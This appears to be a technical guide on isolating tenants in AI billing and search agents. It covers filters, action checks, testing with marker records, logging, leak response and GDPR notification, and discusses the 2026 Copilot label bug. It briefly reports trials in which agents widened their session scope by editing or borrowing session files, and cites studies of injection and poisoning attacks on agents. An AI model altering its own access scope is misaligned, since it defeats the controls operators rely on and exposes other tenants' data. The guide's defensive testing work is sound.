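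Action checks and retrieval filters also produce different false refusals. An action check can refuse a call just because the model left out a field. In Uchibeke's contest, 173 of 2,419 denials were for malformed calls. He thinks attackers sent many of them on purpose, but an honest user whose model sent a malformed call by accident would get the same refusal. That user would at least learn that something went wrong, whereas nobody may notice if a filter wrongly hides an invoice.

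Telling users about hidden documents would help. Microsoft has told customers that its Copilot assistant will show a message when a company's rules exclude a labelled file or email. Such a message is useful within one company, but between tenants it would reveal that a matching document exists, so an operator should show it only for documents from the user's own tenant.

An auditor can replay an action check's decisions if the log contains the facts behind each one. The Passport signs each decision before the tool runs but writes the log entry afterwards, so a crash in between could lose the record. Waiting for the write would add about 9 milliseconds. A search log is harder to use because it may show that a query returned five documents but not who owned them. Recording each result's owner, taken from the source system, would fix this.

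### What the filter's failures leave for the check

This example uses invented figures to show how the controls combine. Suppose an agent handles 1,000,000 requests and the filter fails on 1 in 100,000, contaminating 10 contexts. In 40% of those contexts, the model discloses another tenant's data in its reply. In 5%, it attempts a wrong action, and the action check misses 2% of those attempts.

| | Calculation | Result |
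|---|---|---|
| Disclosures in replies | 10 × 0.40 | 4 |
| Wrong actions without a check | 10 × 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Wrong actions with the check | 10 × 0.05 × 0.02 | 0.01 |

Even a perfect action check would leave all four disclosures. Halving the filter's failure rate would halve every result in the table.

The check is still worth building if wrong actions are much more harmful than disclosures. Suppose a wrong refund does 100 times as much harm as a disclosure. Without the check, an average of half a wrong refund does as much harm as 50 disclosures, far more than the four disclosures from replies. The check reduces the harm from wrong refunds to the equivalent of one disclosure. After that, improving the filter would help more than improving the check further.

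This calculation assumes that the two controls fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose one of the ten filter failures comes from an identity error, and the action check relies on the same wrong identity. The check then stops no wrong actions in that context. The other nine contexts give 9 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.009 wrong actions and the tenth gives 0.05, for a total of 0.059, about six times the original figure.

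In general, the expected number of wrong actions is:

W = N × f × a × [(1 − s) × m + s]

N is the number of requests, f the filter's failure rate, a the share of contaminated contexts in which the model attempts a wrong action, m the check's miss rate, and s the share of filter failures that also defeat the check. With m at 2%, shared failures cause more wrong actions than the check's other misses when s exceeds about 2%. In the example, where s is 10%, eliminating those other misses would only reduce the total from 0.059 to 0.05, so an operator would gain more by looking for errors that both controls share.

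### A bug keeps failing until someone finds it

If a developer removes the tenant condition from one search, that search fails for every request that uses it until someone repairs it. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that each request fails independently.

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a day and 1% of them use the broader search. A new release removes the filter from that search. Assume that each of these 100 daily searches then returns another tenant's data, and that the other rates are unchanged.

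| Time until the operator stops the fault | Contaminated contexts | Disclosures in replies | Wrong actions, independent check | Wrong actions, check shares the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100 | 40 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 7 days | 700 | 280 | 0.7 | 35 |
| 34 days | 3,400 | 1,360 | 3.4 | 170 |

Asana discovered the bug in its tool server 34 days after launch. If this fault occurred once in 1,000 days and the operator stopped it within a day, the long-run average would be 100 failures in 10 million requests, or 1 in 100,000. That is the same rate as in the first example, but all the failures fall on one day. If the operator took 34 days, the average would be 34 times higher with the same code. How quickly the operator finds a fault therefore matters more than an estimated failure rate per request.

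The check's 2% miss rate is misleading for the same reason. A check that compares owners will stop every refund on a Birch invoice and miss every Acorn refund that follows Birch's terms, so its miss rate depends on which of these errors the fault produces.

A working action check can also help an operator detect faults sooner. At 100 contaminated contexts a day, the model would attempt about five wrong actions daily. If even half of these involved another tenant's invoice, the chance of at least one ownership denial on the first day would be about 92% (1 − 0.975^100). Such denials should be rare in normal work, so the operator can set an alert for each one. An assistant that can only search produces no such denials, so its operator has to find faults by other means.

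### Causes that defeat several layers

Adding more checks doesn't help much if they all rely on the same information. Arceo and Narsing's software enforces access at three points: when a request arrives, when the software selects a document store or model, and when it reads stored rows. This protects against a developer forgetting one of them. But all three checks use the attributes that the authentication provider supplied for the user, so they all fail if those attributes match the user to the wrong tenant.

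| Shared cause | How it defeats several layers | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Identity mapping | The filter, the database rule and the action check all receive the wrong tenant | Have the refund service keep its own list of who may issue refunds for each firm |
| Owner tags | The filter and the provenance labels both treat Birch's invoice as Acorn's | Take the owner from the billing database when checking an action or assigning a label |
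| Policy store | One wrong rule reaches every control that reads the store | Keep the ownership rule in the refund service or the database, and release policy changes in stages |
| Administrator error | Every layer correctly enforces a grant that nobody should have made | Require a second person to approve access to another tenant, and let such access expire |

Some sharing between controls is unavoidable, because every control needs to know who the user is. If the identity provider wrongly assigned an Acorn employee to Birch, the refund service's own list would still stop her, because its list for Birch wouldn't include her name. But if an administrator had that list copied automatically from the identity provider, it would repeat the error and wouldn't stop her.

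Separate sources will sometimes disagree about who owns a record. For example, the index may list Acorn as an invoice's owner while the billing database lists Birch. The software should then refuse the action and alert the operator, since one of the records is wrong. This means it will refuse some valid actions after ownership legitimately changes, but it will also expose bad tags that couldn't be found from either source alone.

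Filters and checks can also run in the same program. Uchibeke's design assumes that the agent framework calls the policy engine before each tool runs. If the same framework adds the tenant filter to searches, a faulty upgrade could disable both, but it would not affect a check inside the refund service.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot bug of early 2026

Two layers restrict Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions from a company's email and documents, and one of them partly failed in January and February 2026. The first layer is the user's permissions. Microsoft explains that every prompt runs with the permissions of the user who wrote it, so the answer can draw only on items that user may open. The second layer is a rule that an administrator can add to exclude items with a chosen label, such as "Confidential", even if the user may read them.

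The exclusion rule stopped working for email in Sent Items and Drafts, so Copilot was picking up labelled messages from those folders, though apparently not from others. Microsoft's advisory to customers (CW1226324), quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), attributes this to a "code issue".

Microsoft logged the problem on 3 February and began deploying a fix within three hours, according to The Stack, which saw the alerts. A week later, Microsoft dated the problem to 21 January. Office365ITPros says customers first reported it that day, but The Stack says it is unclear whether the date refers to the first reports or to the update that broke the rule. Either way, the rule had been failing for at least 13 days before Microsoft logged the bug. Microsoft was still rolling out the fix to some customers on 19 February.

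Microsoft told The Stack that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". England's National Health Service similarly said that, in its own case, the emails stayed with their authors and no patient data had been exposed, according to a BBC report cited in Shrivastava (2026), *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*.

There is little independent evidence beyond these statements. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within companies, and according to Fox News, it has not disclosed how many organisations the bug affected. A user could have pasted a summary of a confidential draft into a shared document without realising where the summary came from, and the original email's permissions would not have prevented that.

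If Microsoft's account is right, the second layer still worked because it didn't depend on the labels. The software checked who could open an email separately from whether a label excluded it, so the bug in handling labels didn't affect permissions. If the labels had also determined who could read an email, the same bug might have exposed it to other people.

The case also shows how easily a failed filter goes unnoticed. The advisory listed Office365ITPros' Microsoft 365 account as affected, but the site's author didn't notice anything until a reader commented. When the author later tested the repaired rule with a labelled email about a fictitious project, Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. Running the same test in the Sent Items folder before the fix would probably have revealed the bug.

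Even a working exclusion rule has gaps. According to Microsoft, it doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, and changes can take up to four hours to take effect. An excluded item can still appear among an answer's citations, which would be a leak on a system shared by competitors if the citation's title named the law firm.

### Which controls to combine

The operator of a read-only assistant should focus mainly on controlling what reaches the model. The operator should filter by tenant inside the database or give each tenant its own index, take the tenant's identity from a signed session, and check the few selected documents against the source system's current permissions. Tools that fetch a single invoice need the same ownership check as searches. A scan of replies for other tenants' customer names and invoice numbers is easy to add. Approval prompts and single-use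 credentials can wait, because the assistant can't change anything.

An assistant that searches the web is not fully read-only, because its search terms leave the system. Microsoft offers a rule that stops Copilot from using web search when a prompt contains data such as card numbers. This rule wouldn't catch Birch's price, so an operator with competing tenants should consider switching off web search for tasks that read private records.

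An agent with write access needs all of this, plus a check in each service that carries out an action. Checks on refunds and outgoing emails should come first because these actions are hard to reverse, while checks on drafts that a person will review can come later. The refund service should look up the invoice's owner and calculate the amount itself, and the agent should hold no credential that bypasses the check. Routine emails can use templates. Free-text emails have no owner to look up, so provenance labels may be worth the overhead, particularly if each task normally concerns only one customer.

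When a user has access to many tenants, the operator should first limit the session to the tenant being worked on and start a new context at each switch. Otherwise the retrieval filter and the action check can fail together. If an accountant with access to both Acorn and Birch is working for Acorn, both controls will allow Birch's invoices because the accountant is entitled to see them.

Exclusion rules are also more useful for such users. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* recommends them partly because an attacker who takes over an account with broad permissions could otherwise use the assistant to search everything that account can read. For example, the operator could exclude payroll files from the accountant's agent even though the accountant is allowed to open them directly.

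Narrowing the session to one client adds another input that every layer shares, the accountant's choice of client. If the accountant selects Birch by mistake and then describes Acorn's problem, the filter, the database and the refund service will all work on Birch's records, and none of them will detect the mistake. The screen should therefore show the client's name beside every proposed refund so the accountant can catch the error before any money moves.

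## Testing the backstops and responding to a leak

An operator can run a billing agent for months without learning whether its backstops work. As long as the retrieval filter keeps Birch's invoices away from Acorn, the agent never asks the refund service to refund one while working for Acorn, and Acorn's outgoing email never contains Birch's price for the scan to catch. Unless the operator stages a filter failure in a test system, the backstops are first tested when the filter fails in production.

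### Marker records

Before testing, the operator gives each tenant some records that contain text found nowhere else. If that text turns up in another tenant's session, the operator knows which tenant's records it came from. *ContextLeak* (2025), which audits how much private data leaks from a model's context, uses three kinds of marker text: a string of 64 random hexadecimal digits, a false statement such as "The sun rises in the west", and a string of 16 rare word fragments.

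Random strings are easy to search for and almost never cause false alarms, but a model that summarises an invoice may leave them out. A false fact is more likely to survive rewording, so a tester could give Birch an invoice that contains both, with a random reference number, an invented customer and an odd price, such as $317.43 a chair. Using different markers in the search index, the billing database and the memory store also helps, because the marker that leaks shows which route it took.

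*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes a defence that adds marker strings to retrieved chunks and treats any marker in the model's output as a violation. A test for leaks between tenants has to start before the output, because a Birch marker in Acorn's context is a failure even if it doesn't appear in the reply. The tester should search the context, tool arguments, outgoing messages, memory, caches and logs as well as the reply.

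### Probing with every control on

In the first run, which uses the normal configuration, a test user at each tenant tries to obtain every other tenant's markers. This makes six ordered pairs for three tenants and 1,560 for 40, so a large operator may have to test a sample. The sample should include tenants with unusual arrangements, such as their own index or documents shared with a partner.

Covering every route into the context matters more than trying many wordings. The tester needs at least one probe for each search call, lookup by number, join, cache and memory store. Some faults appear only under particular conditions, so the tester should check a cache by having users at two firms ask the same question within a few minutes, and a connection pool by having many users from different firms send requests at the same time.

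Every probe also needs a matching request that should succeed, because a broken search that returns nothing passes every leak test. An empty result can mislead in other ways too. Baig and colleagues gave their database a list with one valid tenant number and two malformed entries, and got no rows. This did not show that the database rejects the whole list, because the test user had no data under the valid number. When they later tested a real user's access, they also checked that an unrelated credential returned its own tenant's rows.

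### Why the backstops need their own test

A test that finds no leak with every layer on can't show that a backstop works, because the filter may have removed everything the backstop was supposed to catch. *MutMem* (2026) reports an example from a memory system for agents. The system selected planted false passages for 94 of 100 questions without its stored warning labels, and for none with them. Another control, which withholds suspicious passages from the context, was therefore never triggered when the labels were on, so the experiment provides no evidence about it.

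A good overall result can also hide a layer that fails every time. In one combination that *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) tested, the model complied with 100% of the attacks, but the agent software blocked them all. Anyone who looked only at the final result might have concluded that the model had resisted the attacks.

To test the backstops, the operator has to put one tenant's data in another tenant's context on purpose. One way is to switch off the search filter, which is realistic, but the search may not return a Birch invoice every time. Placing the invoice directly in Acorn's context ensures that it is there in every trial. Both methods belong in a test system with invented data, because switching off the filter in production would cause a real leak.

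The tester then repeats the same tasks with different controls on, and records for each harm path which layer stopped it, if any did.

| Retrieval filter | Action check | Output scan | Question for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | Does anything leak in normal use? |
| Off | On | On | Do the backstops limit the harm? |
| Off | Off | On | Does anything else stop a wrong refund? |
| Off | On | Off | Does anything else keep Birch's data out of messages and memory? |
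| Off | Off | Off | How often does the harm occur without any of these controls? |

The other runs are hard to interpret without the last one. Suppose the model works through 50 contaminated contexts with every control off, discloses Birch's data in 20 replies and refunds a Birch invoice in four. With the action check on, it again discloses the data 20 times and attempts four refunds, and the check stops all four. This is weak evidence that the check is reliable, since a check that missed half of all wrong calls would still stop all four about 6% of the time.

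The tester can avoid this problem by sending refund requests directly to the check, bypassing the model. Useful cases include an invoice that belongs to Birch, one that doesn't exist, one with no owner, and one of Acorn's own that the check should allow. Because the check follows fixed rules, a few well-chosen calls are more informative than hundreds of conversations. An output scan depends on wording, so testing it requires many different sentences about the same secret.

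Disabling one control at a time can make a useful control look unnecessary. If the gateway and the refund service both compare owners, switching off either one changes nothing, and a tester might conclude that neither is needed. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) avoids this mistake by comparing a server without defences, two servers that each add a single family of defences, and one with both families and two extra controls. Testing each control alone shows what it can do when the others have failed.

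Switching off a layer also doesn't reproduce single faults that defeat several layers at once. For such faults, the tester should leave every control on and introduce the fault itself, for example by giving a Birch marker Acorn's tag in the search index or putting the wrong tenant in a test user's session record.

### Different ways to switch a layer off

The result of such a test depends on what the software does after a layer is disabled. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied this in BARBICAN, their group's gateway for screening tool calls. Its early stages settle most cases and send uncertain ones to a classifier. They disabled this classifier in several ways and counted how many of the gateway's decisions on 25,000 prompts changed.

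| Change to the classifier | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Off, and its cases count as allowed | 674 |
| Off, and its cases stay unresolved, which usually means blocked | 135 |
| Off, and the gateway uses its normal fallback | 12 |
| On, but always answers "malicious" | 12 |
| On, but always answers "benign" | 140 |

The classifier's apparent contribution varied 56-fold depending on what "off" meant. Most of the 674 changes came from the rule for handling the classifier's cases, not its answers. When the team kept the classifier in place but held its answer constant, the two versions differed on only 152 prompts, all of them attacks. That is the most decisions any classifier in that position could have changed. A much stronger classifier made little difference because the rules after it ignored most of its answers.

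BARBICAN's developers studied only their own system, so the numbers won't carry over to other systems, but the method will. An operator can keep the refund check running but make it always return "deny". If refunds still go through, the decision isn't reaching the refund service, perhaps because someone left the policy engine in log-only mode. Making the check always return "allow" shows whether another layer would stop the same refund. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş turned this idea into an automated test that runs whenever the software changes.

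### Two leakage rates

Arceo and Narsing measure leaks with two rates. The *cross-tenant leakage rate* is the share of probes for another tenant's data that return at least one chunk the user may not see. The *authorisation violation rate* is the share of all calls to the system that return unauthorised data:

- leakage rate = probes that return a forbidden chunk ÷ all cross-tenant probes
- violation rate = calls that return forbidden data ÷ all calls

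If a test consists of 300 ordinary queries and 300 probes, and three probes leak, the leakage rate is 1% and the violation rate is 0.5%. Adding more ordinary queries would lower the violation rate without making the system any safer. The violation rate is still useful because, unlike the leakage rate, it includes leaks from ordinary queries. A test report should give the counts used to calculate both rates.

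Zhang and colleagues define "cross-tenant leakage rate" differently, as the share of answers in which the model reveals another tenant's information, calculated for each ordered pair of tenants and then averaged across the pairs. A system with an unfiltered search and a model that rarely reveals other tenants' information could score close to 100% by Arceo and Narsing's definition and close to zero by this one. The average can also hide a serious fault, so an operator should report the worst pair as well. If 12% of the probes from finance to human resources succeed and the other five pairs have no leaks, the average is 2%.

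### What zero leaks prove

If each trial leaks with probability p, the chance of no leaks in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This gives about 1% for Arceo and Narsing's 300 cross-tenant probes and 3.3% for their 90 injection probes. It would take about 300,000 clean trials to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

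This calculation suits a model because its output can vary from one run to the next. The bound applies only to the tested version of the model and the kind of prompts in the test. If all the prompts are blunt requests for Birch's invoices, a test with no leaks gives no bound on how often the model leaks when a request sounds reasonable.

The calculation works badly for ordinary code, because probes that all use the main search don't test a broader search that runs only when the main one finds nothing. Drawing test requests at random from real traffic helps only if the faulty path is common. If one request in 1,000 uses it, 300 random requests will miss it about 74% of the time (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74). One deliberate test of the broader search would find the fault, so a list of tested code paths is more useful than a large number of probes.

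A result of zero leaks also counts only if the component being tested could have failed. When Baig and colleagues measured how well models resisted injected commands, they at first mistakenly included trials with the safer tool designs, in which none of the 108 attacks succeeded. Combining these with the trials of the ordinary tool would have lowered the leak rate from 35% to 19%, although the models were no more resistant.

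### Tests that check the database and tests that cannot fail

Baig and colleagues found the three wrong deletion settings in their handwritten list of tables by comparing the list with the live database. This comparison makes up 84 of the 228 checks in their test suite. It confirms that each tenant column exists and has the right type, that the deletion setting is correct, and that the database accepts every query the software generates.

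Tests that used only the list would have repeated its errors. Baig and colleagues compare such a list to a cache and write that "an unvalidated cache is a bug with a delay". The same risk applies to an operator's list of tools that write data, or of caches whose keys must include the tenant.

The team also found that some of its earlier tests could not fail. These tests were supposed to check whether a malicious condition could widen a search and whether a user with no tenants received any rows, but the verdict was hard-coded, so it was the same whatever the database returned. The replacement tests calculate the verdict from the tenants in the returned rows.

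An operator can find gaps in the test suite by breaking the software on purpose, a technique called *mutation testing*. In a test copy, a program removes the tenant condition from one search at a time and runs the whole suite after each removal. If the suite still passes, it doesn't detect a missing tenant condition in that search.

### What to log

After a leak, the operator has to work out which contexts contained Birch's data and what happened next. Each log entry should include a request number that links it to the others from the same task.

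| Item to log | Use after a leak |
|---|---|
| Verified user and working tenant | Identifies who made the request and for which firm |
| Tenants in scope when each query ran | Reveals a scope that was too wide or that changed during the task |
| Identifier and owner of every retrieved chunk | Identifies contaminated contexts |
| Policy version | Connects wrong decisions to a particular release |
| Decision and the rule behind it | Separates calls that ran from calls that the check refused |
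| Target, such as an invoice, an email recipient or a memory note | Locates money to recover and data to delete |

The list of chunks should also include memory notes, cached answers and tool results, because another tenant's data can arrive through any of them. The log needs only identifiers, not the text itself, so an investigator can look up the originals without the log becoming another store of leaked data.

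The log should record the scope in force at each query. In 12 trials by Baig and colleagues, agents changed which hotel their session could reach. The team's first detector looked for sessions that used an unexpected file and found only five of the 12, because the other seven agents had edited the file they already had. The logged scopes revealed all 12. Some agents also used a session file from another trial, and the log attributed their actions to that trial. Detecting a borrowed credential requires logging something the credential doesn't determine, such as the program or machine that sent the request.

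The operator must also keep logs long enough to cover the whole leak. Asana's fault lasted 34 days, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost evidence from the first few days.

### What should trigger an alert

The most useful alert fires whenever a chunk belongs to a tenant other than the one the agent is working for. One mismatch is enough to justify an alert, because there should be none in a system that limits each task to one tenant. The software should also withhold the chunk, because the model could use it before anyone reads the alert. The check should look up the chunk's owner in the source system, because it would miss mistagged chunks if it relied on their tags.

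Other events also deserve an alert:

- the action check refuses a call because another tenant owns the target
- a marker appears outside its own tenant's data
- a retrieved chunk has no owner, or two systems disagree about its owner
- the tenants in scope change during a task
- someone switches off a filter or puts a check in log-only mode in production

Documents shared on purpose and reports that cover several clients will set off the first alert unless the software has a record of the permission. The operator should add these exceptions one by one, because a general exception for accountants would turn off the alert for the users who can reach the most data. The operator should also test the alerts, for example by placing a marker from one invented tenant in another's context without warning the staff on duty and measuring how long they take to respond.

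### Responding to a leak

Once an alert proves genuine, the order of the next steps matters, mainly because cleaning up too early destroys evidence.

1. Stop the affected tools. If nobody knows the cause yet, this means every tool that shares the suspect search, cache or credential.
2. Revoke the tools' tokens and close their database connections, including pooled ones. Otherwise, a session that already has the wrong scope can continue. Asana reset all of its customers' connections before it reopened its server.
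3. Preserve the logs, together with copies of the caches and memory stores. Few people should have access to these copies, because they contain the leaked data.
4. Purge the caches, memories and conversation histories that hold the data, along with any summaries that a model derived from them.
5. Establish who saw what. An item that reached only the context is less serious than one that a person read or that the agent emailed to an outsider.
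6. Reverse wrong actions. The operator can recover a refund or restore a record, but can only ask the recipient of an email to delete it.
7. Notify both tenants. Birch needs to know which of its data leaked and to whom. Acorn needs to know which answers and actions may be wrong, without learning more about Birch.

Some of these steps can overlap, and the first notice should not wait until the investigation is complete.

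Deletion requests sometimes failed in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so after a purge the operator should search for the leaked records' identifiers and distinctive phrases. A summary of those records may contain neither, so it is safer to delete everything the agent saved after the first contaminated request and rebuild it from clean sources.

To find wrong actions, investigators have to review every action the agent took after another tenant's data entered the context, including any requests it declined. They can't rely on the refund check's refusals, because a refund on Acorn's own invoice that followed Birch's terms would have passed every check.

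Before the tools go back into service, the operator should add a test that reproduces the leak on the old code and passes on the repaired code.

### Duties under the GDPR

If the leaked records contain personal data, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may require notification. The GDPR distinguishes a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Typically, Acorn and Birch would be controllers of their customers' data, and the company that runs the billing agent would be their processor.

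Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a legal guide, explains that a breach includes any unauthorised disclosure that results from a breach of security. A missing filter can be enough, even without an attacker. The GDPR duty applies only if personal data leaked, such as the name of the person who ordered the chairs. If only business data leaked, such as a chair price, the operator's contract with Birch may still require a notice.

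Article 33 of the GDPR requires a processor to notify the controller "without undue delay after becoming aware of a personal data breach", but sets no fixed number of hours for this. The controller must notify the supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A controller that takes longer than 72 hours must give reasons.

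Suppose the operator finds the leak at 9 a.m. on Monday and tells Birch at 3 p.m. If Birch did not already know, its 72 hours to report the breach end at 3 p.m. on Thursday. If the agent also emailed details of Acorn's customer to Birch, Acorn may have to report a breach of its own.

According to Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, the controller can send the information in stages and must document even breaches it doesn't have to report. If the risk to people is high, it must also inform them directly under Article 34.

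These limits may change. Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus* reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring controllers to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and giving them 96 hours to do it. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, backed both changes on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). This is only the Council's negotiating position. Talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. For now, operators should plan for 72 hours.
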